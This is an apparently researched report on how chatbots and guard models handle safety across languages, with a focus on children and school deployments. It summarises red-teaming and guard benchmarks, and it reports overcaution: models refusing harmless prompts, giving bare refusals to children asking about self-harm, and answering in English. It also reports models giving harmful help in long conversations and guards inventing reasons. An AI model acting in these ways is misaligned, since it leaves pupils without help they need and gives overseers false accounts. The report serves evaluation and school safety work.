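A guard model leaves the chatbot unchanged, so a school or company can add one to a model it can't retrain. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, built guards for 17 languages, all high- or medium-resource. About three quarters of the 1.91 million training examples were machine translations from English, and the rest came from real conversations.

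PolyGuard's developers compared guards by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful messages a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On their own test, the best PolyGuard model scored 87.1 for harmful requests and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0. PolyGuard was still weaker outside English on tests by other researchers. Its F1 on MultiJail was 93.9 in English and 86.4 in other languages, and its F1 on XSafety was 72.1 in English and 35.3 in other languages. OpenAI's and Google's moderation services also did worse outside English on both tests.

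Guard developers often advertise how many languages their models cover. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages but relies heavily on translated English data. According to *SingGuard* (2026), a Qwen3Guard model scored 84.1 on PolyGuard's translated test prompts but 52.0 on RTP-LX, whose toxic prompts are closer to real use in each language. Several guards did badly because they missed too many unsafe prompts outside English. The two tests also cover different harms, so language doesn't explain the whole drop.

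Training data can also exclude ordinary ways of writing a language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), whose languages include Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, instructed its translation model to write Hindi only in Devanagari script. The guard would therefore have to handle romanised Hindi, which is common online, without training on translated examples of it.

For languages with little data, some developers rely on transfer between similar languages. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains a guard on 13 high-resource ones, one or two from each group. This avoids collecting labels in the other 87. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites sharp drops in accuracy on prompts adapted to African languages, so a buyer would need to see results on native prompts before relying on such a guard in those 87 languages.

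### Translating a message before checking it

Guards work best in English, so one approach is to translate everything into English first. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built such a filter for 132 languages in *X-Guard*. One component identifies the language, and a second translates the message if it isn't in English. A third, a model with 3 billion parameters, then writes a short assessment of the English text and labels it safe or unsafe.

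The filter was right 97.2% of the time in English and 70.4% across the 132 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to failures by the translator. A guard can't detect harmful meaning that the translation has lost, so if the translator keeps the harmful meaning of 80% of unsafe messages, a guard that catches 97% of those will catch only about 78% of all unsafe messages.

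Translating text before filtering it isn't always more accurate, even in a high-resource language. In French, the filter was right 70.4% of the time, while the larger version of Llama Guard 3, which classifies French text directly, was right 87.2% of the time. In Hindi, the filter did better, at 85.0% to Llama Guard's 72.8%. The quality of the translator and guard evidently matters more than whether the text is translated first.

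Idioms are a likely weak point. In Swahili, *kupiga maji* literally means "to hit water" but can mean to drink alcohol, so a literal translation of a teenager's question about drinking would look harmless. X-Guard's test could hardly reveal such errors, because Google's software had translated the test messages from English. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their filter has limited ability to recognize native slang or culture-specific harms.

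Another test used 100 prompts that combined separate questions in languages such as Nepali, Arabic and Vietnamese. The filter translates the parts one by one and classified 83% of these prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard. Everyday code-switching is harder to split up because speakers may change language in the middle of a sentence.

The extra steps also take time. If translation takes 0.4 seconds and the check takes 0.3, running them one after another on both the user's message and the chatbot's answer adds 1.4 seconds. The user also has to wait for the model to finish its answer before the filter can check it. The few-shot repair by Aziz and colleagues avoids most of this delay by reading the model's activations, but it needs access to the model.

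### Filters in Farsi and Portuguese

Two smaller tests show how a filter can depend on the language of its instructions. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from Mozilla.ai, used 30 questions about asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered them, and three filters scored each answer against a written safety policy, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. Both versions of the policy had the same meaning, so each filter should have given an answer the same score with either one.

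The guard Glider changed its score for the same answer by at least two points on a five-point scale in 78 of 180 cases. GPT-5-nano, used as a guard, changed its verdict in about 27 of 180. FlowJudge was inconsistent in only three cases, but it gave high scores to nearly everything, including Farsi answers that a human rater had marked down. The guards also produced false reasons, such as quoting names that weren't in the answer, and did so more often when Farsi was involved.

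Mozilla.ai ran the test with its own software for comparing guards, and one of the researchers provided all the human ratings. Two of the guards were too slow and used too much memory for repeat runs, so some of their inconsistency could be chance. The result is still a good reason to test a guard with the exact policy text it will use.

Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026), in *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs*, tested a simpler measure, a standing instruction that tells the model to be safe. Two of the three researchers work for the translation company Unbabel/TransPerfect, and the study compares the company's models with GPT-4o. In Portuguese, the instruction raised the share of appropriate answers from 80.0% to 89.3% for one company model, from 85.3% to 92.0% for another, and from 89.3% to 92.0% for GPT-4o. The percentages fit a sample of about 75 prompts, so GPT-4o's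 improvement is two answers.

The same models were poor at moderation. GPT-4o correctly named the type of harm in a Portuguese prompt 72.0% of the time with the better of two sets of instructions, and the company's models did so 50.7% and 36.0% of the time. Naming the exact category is harder than deciding whether to block a message, but the results don't support using a general chatbot as a guard without testing it. A single annotator did most of the grading, and the study's finding that the company's best models are safer than GPT-4o needs independent confirmation.

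### What the remedies cost

Over-refusal can outweigh the benefit of safety training, because harmless questions about sensitive subjects are far more common than harmful ones. If users sent ten of these harmless questions for every harmful request, then based on the figures in *How I Aligned Your Model*, the training would cause about nine extra wrongful refusals for each unsafe answer it prevented in Olmo. In Llama, it would cause about one extra wrongful refusal for every two unsafe answers prevented. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels on the test's harmless prompts, so the test is an imperfect measure of over-refusal, but the difference between the models is large.

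On the same test, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss rarely gave unsafe answers, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts. Qwen3.5-27B had the same attack success rate and refused only 3.5% of them. At least on this test, a model can refuse harmful prompts across many languages without also refusing many harmless ones.

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested whether models already refuse more harmless prompts in languages with less text. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to five leading models in each of the EU's 24 official languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered more harmful prompts in languages with less text, but none of the five models refused significantly more harmless ones. Any extra over-refusal in these languages may therefore come from careless remedies.

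Answering in the wrong language is another drawback, and attack success rates don't measure it. In the test by Krasnodębska and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b almost always refused with the same short English sentence, whatever language the user wrote in. Kanepajs and colleagues note that telling a model to "think in English" may make it safer but less useful for questions that depend on the local language.

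Paying native speakers to write prompts is fairly inexpensive. Writing and checking 100 prompts per language, as many as Aakanksha and colleagues used, would cost $900 at ten minutes per prompt and $54 an hour, the top rate paid for RTP-LX. Developers can also avoid paying for written answers by training on questions alone, as *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) does. For low-resource languages, the harder part is finding qualified people and checking the thousands of examples that a model then generates from their prompts.

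### Remedies for each resource tier

For high-resource languages, the evidence supports safety training in each language, using both harmless and harmful examples. English-only training carries over fairly well to these languages, but it can cause a small model to answer in English when prompted in another language. A filter that works directly in the prompt's language is a sensible second layer. Translating the text first adds delay and, as the French result shows, can make the filter worse.

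Medium-resource languages can gain the most from training. Aya improved most in Arabic and Hindi, and the larger Llama model needed examples from all 12 languages to become safe in Slovenian. Guards are less dependable in these languages, so developers should use prompts from native speakers to compare a guard that reads the original text with one that translates it first. In the X-Guard test, the translating guard did better than Llama Guard in Hindi and Thai.

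The best approach for a low-resource language depends first on whether the model can hold a conversation in it. If it can, broad multilingual training is the best option, since its benefits seem to reach languages outside the training set. If the model barely understands the language, as was the case with Llama 2 and Hausa, safety examples won't make up for the missing pretraining, and the developer needs a different model or much more text in that language. A translating filter can be a stopgap if native speakers have tested it, but 70% accuracy is too low for it to be the only protection.

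## What tests with children's questions show across languages

Most of the tests described so far measure how a chatbot responds to people who want something harmful. Children sometimes want that too, but a child who asks in Urdu what to do when they feel like hurting themselves is asking for help. If the chatbot simply refuses to discuss it, most red-teaming studies would count that as a success. A good answer would take the child's feelings seriously and tell them to stay near other people and find an adult they trust.

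Attack success rates can therefore mislead a school choosing a chatbot. A chatbot that refuses more questions about bullying, sex or self-harm in Hindi than in English will look safer in Hindi, even if it helps fewer of the children who ask. Tests of over-refusal don't solve this, because they use harmless questions, and a child's question about self-harm can be a sign that the child is in danger.

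### How KIDBench grades an answer

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, introduced KIDBench, a set of questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. They wrote the questions about situations that recurred in public posts where parents, teachers and childcare workers described children's questions. The set has 50 questions in each of ten categories: sex and boundaries, self-harm and mental health, bullying, right and wrong, physical health, school rules, family and friends, online safety, prejudice, and ordinary curiosity. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology considered the questions representative of what children ask.

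The test presents each question in three ways. In the first, nothing suggests that the user is a child, as when someone asks whether it is safe to share their real name online. In the second, the user mentions that a new friend in a game has asked for it. In the third, the user asks the plain question again, but the developer has told the model in a system instruction, before the conversation starts, that the user is a child aged 7 to 11.

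An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on content safety, suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries, which include sending the child to an appropriate adult when necessary. The overall score is the average of the five, so a bare refusal could get 5 for content safety but only 2.6 overall if it scores 2 on the other four.

That is close to how the models did on self-harm. When nothing suggested that a child was asking, the 13 models averaged 2.46 on self-harm questions in English, compared with 3.82 on questions of ordinary curiosity. The judge found that 83.8% of the self-harm answers were refusals without adequate guidance.

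Nobody has directly compared the scores from the judge, DeepSeek, with experts' scores. On a sample of 100 answers, six other models each gave average scores 0.08 to 0.47 points higher than DeepSeek's. Small differences between languages are therefore weak evidence, especially as DeepSeek could be stricter in one language than another.

### What changes when the model knows the child's age

Every model did better when the question suggested a child, and better still when the system instruction stated the age. These are the overall scores of five of them in English:

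| Model | No sign of age | Child implied | Age stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.87 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2.74 | 3.52 | 4.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.03 | 4.00 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.06 | 3.99 | 4.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.92 | 4.27 | 4.87 |

Across all 13 models, implying that a child was asking raised the score by an average of 0.89 points, and stating the child's age raised it by 1.67. The low scores in the first column partly result from the test's design, because a model asked only how babies are made has no reason to answer as if to an eight-year-old. The judge found answers unsuited to a child's development in 88.0% of these cases. But real children also ask questions without mentioning their age, so a school can't rely on pupils to mention it.

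Some failures would matter for users of any age. Arif and colleagues separately examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. About a quarter of the answers told the child to talk to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be causing the harm. Only 30.8% explicitly recommended talking to an adult outside the situation.

Training can also make a model answer as if to a child. Arif and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on 22,097 answers that the judge had given full marks, and its score on plain questions rose from 2.81 to 4.92. The same judge graded the trained model, so the new score is probably too high. But in a comparison of 90 pairs of answers, each of the three human annotators also preferred the trained model more often than Qwen 3.6-27B, the best of the original 13. A model that treats everyone as a young child would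 suit primary schools better than secondary schools. Arif and colleagues compared the trained model across age cues, countries and conversation turns, but not across languages.

### Scores in Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu

GPT-5.5 translated the plain questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Native speakers checked 100 translations in each language and gave the top rating to 98% of the Hindi and Urdu translations and 90% of the Mandarin ones. The table shows the content safety score first, with the overall score in brackets.

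| Model | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.65 (2.79) | 2.93 (2.25) | 2.33 (1.99) | 1.51 (1.27) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.92 (3.14) | 3.99 (3.07) | 3.76 (2.96) | 3.33 (2.63) |
| Qwen 3-8B | 3.90 (2.93) | 3.85 (2.86) | 3.13 (2.50) | 2.69 (2.23) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 4.16 (3.13) | 4.21 (3.17) | 4.17 (3.28) | 4.13 (3.27) |
| Gemma 4-31B | 3.92 (2.82) | 3.98 (3.11) | 4.12 (3.41) | 4.08 (3.34) |
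| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.86 (2.92) | 3.80 (3.05) | 3.99 (3.33) | 3.96 (3.25) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.98 (3.06) | 3.98 (3.05) | 3.75 (2.90) | 3.78 (2.90) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.87 (3.03) | 4.01 (3.24) | 3.90 (3.20) | 3.85 (3.18) |

The average overall score for the 13 models was 2.96 in English, 3.00 in Mandarin, 2.94 in Hindi and 2.69 in Urdu. The Urdu score was significantly lower than the other three, while the Hindi and English scores did not differ significantly. But few models followed this pattern. Llama 3.2-3B scored less than half as high in Urdu as in English, while five of the 13 models scored higher in Urdu. Most of the large drops were in small models, which supports the view that the gap depends on the model.

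The smallest Llama probably did badly in Urdu because its Urdu is weak. Its score on everyday questions, such as why the sky is blue, fell from 3.65 to 1.78. A model that can't answer these questions in Urdu would also do badly on questions about self-harm, even if its safety training had carried over perfectly. More safety examples would help it little, just as Shen and colleagues found that they helped Llama 2 little in languages it could hardly use.

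Gemma 4-31B scored higher outside English, but mostly for the manner of its answers. Its content safety score was only 0.16 points higher in Urdu than in English, while its scores for emotional support and suitability for the child's age were 0.74 and 0.80 points higher. Its Urdu answers may have been simpler and warmer, much as Anthropic found that Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic. The judge may also have been more generous in Urdu. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

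The bigger limitation is that Arif and colleagues translated only the plain questions, because clues that suggest a child in English might sound unnatural in translation. The scores in other languages therefore come from prompts that gave no sign the user was a child. Stating the age made a much bigger difference in English than switching to Urdu did on average, but nobody knows whether stating it works as well when the child writes in Urdu. The models were also instructed to reply in the user's language, so the test provides little evidence about how often a child would get an answer in English instead.

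### When the child keeps asking

Children often follow an answer with another question. To imitate this, Arif and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B play a child in 100 scenarios, each with five questions and five answers. They suppressed the model's refusals so it would stay in character on difficult subjects. Human annotators rated 70% of a sample of its questions as clearly childlike, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not childlike.

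GPT-5 Mini's answers stayed about equally good throughout. Llama 3.3-70B's scores fell by about 0.2 points per turn, or 0.8 between the first answer and the fifth. On self-harm, with the child's age stated, they fell by about half a point per turn. Stating the age raised scores overall but did not significantly slow the decline.

The decline came mainly from more generic refusals and less emotional support, and only to a small extent from more harmful content. In the longer conversations that Marx and Dunaiski tested, by contrast, models eventually gave harmful help. A test that counted only unsafe answers could miss this decline, because a chatbot that stops talking to a distressed child has not given an unsafe answer. Some firmness in later answers was appropriate, though, because many of the simulated children had a hidden goal, such as drawing out more detail than a child should have.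 All of these conversations were in English.

### Advice for a child in a particular country

A sensible answer can also depend on where the child lives. In another English-language test, the system instruction gave the child's country as well as their age, and the judge used written rules for China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Under the Chinese rules, an answer about depression should not send the child only to their parents, who may mistake the symptoms for laziness. The Indian rules favour a national child helpline and a wider circle of relatives. None of the four sets of rules changes the basic protections against harm.

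Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. Qwen 3.6-27B had the highest average in every country, but on self-harm it scored 4.78 for Nigeria and only 2.51 for China. A model may therefore comfort a child well but refer them to the wrong person.

Arif and colleagues wrote the rules themselves from public sources, and people from the same country often disagreed about which answers suited that country. When three Nigerians compared pairs of answers, their agreement was only 0.33, on a scale where 1 means they always agreed. Agreement among three Chinese annotators was 0.62. These results support testing local advice, but they don't establish what good advice is in each country.

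### What pupils asked a school chatbot

For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) interviewed two primary school teachers in Singapore who had used chatbots in science lessons, and read nearly 27,000 anonymous prompts from school chatbots there. Pupils asked about sex and crimes, and swore at the chatbot. One pupil asked whether their mother was right to call them a mistake. A filter that looks for words about self-harm could easily miss that question, and a refusal would be a poor reply to it.

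One teacher noticed that inappropriate questions were far more common when pupils worked alone than in groups, where classmates would tell the teacher. Both teachers thought it impractical to read every conversation. The logs did not identify pupils, so it is unclear whether a few pupils or many asked these questions.

Khoo and colleagues then wrote 299 prompts in six categories, based partly on the logs, and tested six models with four system instructions. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

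| System instruction | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant for children | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29.4% | 6.4% |
| Maths tutor for 12-year-olds | 56.2% | 28.8% | 65.9% | 17.1% |
| Same, and answer nothing irrelevant | 97.0% | 76.6% | 87.3% | 22.4% |
| Same, and keep answers safe and suitable for the age | 89.3% | 44.1% | 66.6% | 19.1% |

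Khoo and colleagues treat a higher refusal rate as safer. By that measure, telling the models to be safe made all six less safe. More likely, the third instruction made the models refuse anything that wasn't maths, and the fourth led them to engage with some questions again. The test can't show whether their answers were good or bad.

Its grading has a related problem. One prompt asks whether a phone can be recharged in a microwave. The judge would probably count "No, it could catch fire" as a failure because it engages with the question, but an answer that sends a sad child to a professional counts as a refusal. The 4.3% for GPT-4o-mini therefore doesn't mean that 95.7% of its answers were harmful.

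The results show how much a sentence of instructions can change a model's behaviour. But Khoo and colleagues give example prompts only in English and don't report results by language. A school can't assume that an English instruction to stay on the subject will have the same effect when a pupil writes in Tamil.

### Homework requests with a hidden purpose

Pupils also try to get chatbots to do their work. *EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with requests that look like normal schoolwork but have another purpose, such as getting an essay to hand in. Its 2,639 scenarios combine topics from American science, maths, computing and history curricula with common uses of chatbots by pupils and teachers, and with 28 kinds of risk. Another model turned the scenarios into single requests, scripted conversations, and live conversations in which it adapted to the chatbot's replies.

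The grading counts both refusals and answers that redirect the pupil to something better as safe, but records them separately. An answer that gives the pupil what they wanted counts as a successful attack, even with a warning. On average, attacks on the ten models succeeded 29.9% of the time with single requests, 38.3% in scripted conversations and 53.6% in live ones. GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest overall rate, at 11.4%. It redirected pupils more often than Gemma-4-12B, which had the next lowest rate and relied more on refusals.

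These rates include pupils' attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how often the models gave dangerous answers. Attempts to cheat succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for attempts to get harmful content. The models refused only about 1% of the cheating requests, perhaps because helping with an essay is usually harmless.

Park and colleagues also tested ways to reduce these failures on a sample of 260 scenarios. Telling the model that it was an educational assistant lowered the attack success rate only from 41.8% to 37.9%. Adding the guard model ShieldGemma lowered it to 35.6%, and giving that guard a written list of educational risks lowered it to 11.7%. The comparison covers only attack success, so it does not show whether the stricter guard also blocked ordinary homework questions.

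In KIDBench, by contrast, adding one sentence about the child's age greatly improved the answers. The difference makes sense, because a model can use simpler words if it knows a sincere child's age, but it can't tell from a pupil's age that the pupil plans to hand in the essay. Park and colleagues don't break down their main results by language, and they recommend adapting the test to other countries' curricula.

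### OpenAI's tests for users under 18

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card update from August, includes the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18. The tests cover six subjects and use difficult examples based on real conversations, so the scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 out of 1 on self-harm and 0.971 on sexual content, but 0.865 on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, and 0.808 on eating disorders. The 14-year-old who asks how to buy alcohol would fall under age-restricted goods.

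OpenAI reports one score per subject and doesn't break the scores down by language. The tests may also be small. The previous model had scored 0.635 on eating disorders in June, yet OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between the models. This would make sense if the category had few examples, and dividing them by language would leave even fewer for each one.

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers apply to users whom OpenAI believes may be under 18. If OpenAI is worse at recognising teenagers who write in Swahili, they could get answers meant for adults even if the protections work in Swahili. The system card doesn't report on this.

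### Teenagers who use low-resource or mixed languages

None of these tests has published results for teenagers writing in low-resource languages such as Swahili or Hausa, or mixing two languages in one message. Only KIDBench has published results by language. Those results cover children up to age 11 and four languages, of which Urdu is the closest to a low-resource language. The models had no information about the child's age.

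Scores for younger children are a poor substitute for scores for teenagers. An eight-year-old who asks about sex needs a short, simple explanation, while a 16-year-old may need accurate information about contraception, so an answer that gets full marks for the younger child could fail the older one. A teenager may also hint at self-harm in slang that wouldn't appear in a translated question or a younger child's question.

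Testing each language separately doesn't cover messages that mix languages either, as Llama's results in Kazakh and Russian showed. But those results came from direct harmful questions in a test set, so the model might respond differently to a sincere message from a teenager.

Younger pupils may find it easier to talk to a chatbot than to type. RedVox found a language gap in speech models, so a chatbot's results on typed questions may not apply when the same child speaks.

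Onuoha and colleagues found that some languages lack native-language material on self-harm, so anyone who wants to know how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager in Hausa will first have to ask Hausa speakers to write the questions.

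## How a multilingual school network can test and run a chatbot

Schools have begun giving chatbots to thousands of pupils before anyone has published such tests. A network planning to do the same can learn from Estonia, which has offered one chatbot to most of its upper secondary pupils, and from official rules in England and the EU. But the network will have to do much of the language-by-language testing itself.

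### Estonia's national programme

Estonia calls its programme AI Leap, or TI-Hüpe in Estonian. By May 2026, 154 of the country's 156 upper secondary schools had joined, according to slides from TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs it. The foundation had invited 19,674 pupils to use its learning app. Of these, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 were using the app each month. In 2026/27 the programme is due to add 38,000 pupils from vocational schools and the new tenth grade.

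The app runs on ChatGPT Edu, but its developers have set it to ask pupils questions rather than give them answers. It replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written partly with AI. Pupils' home languages include Russian and 17 others, according to research cited in *Digimängud I kooliastme muukeelsete õpilaste matemaatikaõppes*, a University of Tartu thesis on maths teaching. Schools began switching to Estonian-language teaching in 2024/25, so the app's language matches the country's policy.

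Replying in one language makes the app easier to test, because graders need to read only Estonian answers. But pupils can still type in Russian, and a pupil who writes about self-harm in Russian might get a sensible answer in a language they read less well. Neither the slides nor the case study mentions an exception for such messages. In a spring 2026 survey, pupils complained that the Estonian default was confusing when they were studying foreign languages. Only 182 pupils took part, and the slides don't separate their answers by home language.

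Apolitical reports that the developers continually test the app against 19 tutoring criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts pupils to catch their own mistakes. The app can also recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the pupil to Estonian support services, but the case study gives no error rate for this in any language.

Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation, has explained why safeguards need local versions. He says in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that pupils use chatbots like "diaries", mixing schoolwork with personal matters. A chatbot that told a distressed Estonian pupil to call 911 would give them the American emergency number instead of 112. Visak also told Plantera, in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*, that general advice sometimes fails a pupil who needs help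 immediately.

One of the programme's partners, the Institute of the Estonian Language, publishes more about the underlying models on its public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*. Its six tests cover subjects such as idioms, terminology and resistance to propaganda. Judging by their names, none appears to test responses to self-harm or requests for dangerous help. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the tests it has taken, so a model that skipped the propaganda test could rank above one that did badly on it.

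In its propaganda test, the institute asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Many models were much less resistant to Russian propaganda when the questions were in Russian, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored significantly lower in Russian than in English, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The subject matters to Estonian schools, but the institute tested the models without the school app's instructions, which could widen or narrow the gap between languages.

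Singapore also has school chatbots and pupils with several home languages, but MinorBench, which drew on those pupils' prompts, has no results by language.

### England's product standards

England's Department for Education calls for products to detect and filter prohibited content "across multiple languages, images, common misspellings and abbreviations" in its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026. Filtering should also keep working throughout a conversation, which matters because models often do worse in long conversations than on single requests.

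The department doesn't specify any languages, a number of test prompts or a pass mark. A supplier could test its filter in French and Spanish and claim to meet the standard, even if most of a school's bilingual pupils speak Urdu or Somali. The standards are guidance, written mainly for suppliers, so a school that wants test results in Urdu needs to require them in its contract.

Other parts of the standards are more useful for writing such a contract. Suppliers should test with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test new versions or models before release. Products should detect signs of distress, direct the pupil to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead (the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils from harm). If a product can do this only in English, a pupil who writes in Urdu gets less protection, even if the chatbot's answer is good.

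The department also points schools to their duties under the Equality Act 2010. The Act doesn't list language as a protected characteristic, but it protects people from discrimination because of their ethnic or national origins. A tool that works badly in the language of one ethnic group could therefore raise legal as well as practical questions.

### What EU law requires of a tutoring chatbot

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education. Providers of these systems must assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law (Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) postponed them. For education, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus regulation has been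 published*.

Many tutoring chatbots won't be high-risk even then. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that gives pupils feedback and guidance as they learn is not high-risk. A learning assistant becomes high-risk if its reports include grades and the teacher uses them to decide a pupil's final grade. A system that recommends whether a pupil belongs in a beginner or an advanced class is also high-risk.

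In education, the classification depends on whether a system is intended to affect grades, admission or progress. A homework tutor would therefore fall outside the high-risk category for education even if it responded badly to a pupil's message about self-harm. The guidelines are not binding, and a final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*.

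Some legal duties already apply to tutoring chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, users have had to be told that they are talking to a chatbot. According to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions, the amending law was not expected to move that deadline. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a school that wanted software to detect distress in pupils' voices would need to check that it fits the exception. Neither rule requires anyone to test a tutoring chatbot in the languages pupils use.

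### Finding out what pupils type

A network therefore has to set its own requirements. Most of the procedure below is inferred from general tests of chatbots. Estonia has shown that a school programme can keep testing its own app, but it hasn't published evidence that testing by language reduces harm to pupils.

The first step is to list the languages pupils type. School records usually give a pupil's home language, but a pupil who speaks Urdu at home may write to a chatbot in English, in Urdu script, in Urdu spelled with Latin letters, or in a mixture. An anonymous survey can cover each of these. Chat logs would be more accurate, but a school may not be allowed to read them. In Estonia, a pupil's chats with AI count as private correspondence, and teachers can't see them without the pupil's consent, according to GovInsider.

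The network should separately test each common way that pupils write, because the studies of mixed Kazakh and Russian and of romanised Hindi show that results for one form may not hold for another. If only a few pupils use a language, a full test may cost too much, but the network can at least run a basic check of the most serious topics.

### What to ask the vendor

A vendor that builds on another company's model will often pass on that company's safety results. These describe the model without the vendor's instructions and filters, and they may combine several languages in one score. For each language on its list, the network should ask the vendor:

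- How many prompts did it use, and did native speakers write them or were they translations?
- What shares of the answers were unsafe, wrongly refused, irrelevant, or in the wrong language?
- Does the filter read the original message or a translation, and how often does it miss harmful messages?
- Which crisis services does the product recommend, and do they have staff who speak the language?
- Will the vendor give notice before it changes the underlying model?

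If the vendor has no test results for a language, the product may still be safe in it, but the network will have to pay for more of the testing. For example, if the vendor has good results for Hindi and none for Urdu, the network can spend more of its own budget on Urdu.

### Writing prompts with teachers and counsellors

Counsellors know how distressed pupils hint at a problem, and teachers know how pupils disguise a request to cheat. They may not speak all the network's languages, so they can describe a situation and have a native speaker write what a pupil would type. The network shouldn't copy real pupils' messages, because classmates could recognise them. It also shouldn't ask pupils to write about self-harm.

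Visak's remark about diaries suggests including conversations that start with homework and turn personal. For instance, a pupil might ask for help with an essay about family and then mention being afraid to go home. To detect over-refusal, the set also needs harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as contraception in a biology lesson or separatism in a history lesson.

Before running the test, the writers should agree what a good answer to each prompt would include. A good answer to the pupil who is afraid to go home might tell them to find a trusted adult outside the home and give them a local helpline. The writers should also check that someone at the helpline speaks the pupil's language.

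Some prompts should mean the same thing in every language, because a comparison between languages is fair only if the prompts are equally difficult. Others should use a community's slang and cover subjects its families don't discuss, and the network should report those results separately. At $9 a prompt, the top rate estimated earlier, 370 prompts would cost about $3,300 per language.

### Testing the whole product

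The network should test the product with the same instructions, filters and age settings that pupils will have, because MinorBench and KIDBench both found that a sentence of instructions can greatly change a model's answers.

Testers can use accounts for imaginary pupils of different ages. They should record what the model wrote, what the filter blocked and what the pupil would have seen. If the vendor can provide only what the pupil would have seen, testers can tell from a bad answer that the product failed, but not which part needs repair. They should also try the voice function if pupils will have it, and continue some conversations for at least five turns.

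Testers should also check the alerts. If a product is supposed to notify the safeguarding lead when a pupil mentions suicide, a tester can send such a message in every language on the list and check whether the notification arrives. The safeguarding lead should know about the test in advance, so that nobody mistakes it for an emergency or dismisses a real alert as a test.

### How many prompts are enough

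Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to none of 300 Urdu prompts. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers therefore say that the 95% upper bound is 1%. They can find the bound for any number of prompts n by solving:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 30 prompts, the answer is close to 3/n.

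| Prompts with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A demonstration in which a vendor shows 30 good answers in Urdu is thus compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

Comparing two languages takes more prompts than many people would expect. Suppose the chatbot gives bad answers to 2% of prompts in English and 6% in Urdu, and the network wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The usual approximate formula for the number of prompts in each language is:

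n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.06, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 370 prompts per language. On average, the network would find about seven failures in English and 22 in Urdu. It would need about 1,140 prompts per language to tell 2% from 4%, and about 3,800 to tell 2% from 3%. Few school networks could run that many prompts, so most should expect to find only large gaps.

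If each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a network that compares eight languages with English has up to about a one in three chance of at least one. It can use new prompts to retest a language that seems worse, and take precautions while it waits for the result.

### Repeating prompts without counting them twice

Testers should send at least the most serious prompts several times, because a chatbot's answers vary between runs. But repeats of a prompt don't count as independent prompts, and neither do lightly reworded versions. Suppose a vendor sends 60 prompts five times each and reports no failures in 300 answers. If the chatbot always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the 300 answers are no more informative than 60, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% instead of 1%. For most chatbots, the bound is somewhere between the two. A sensible plan is to run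 all 370 prompts once, then repeat 50 of the most serious ones ten times and report those results separately.

### Having speakers grade the answers

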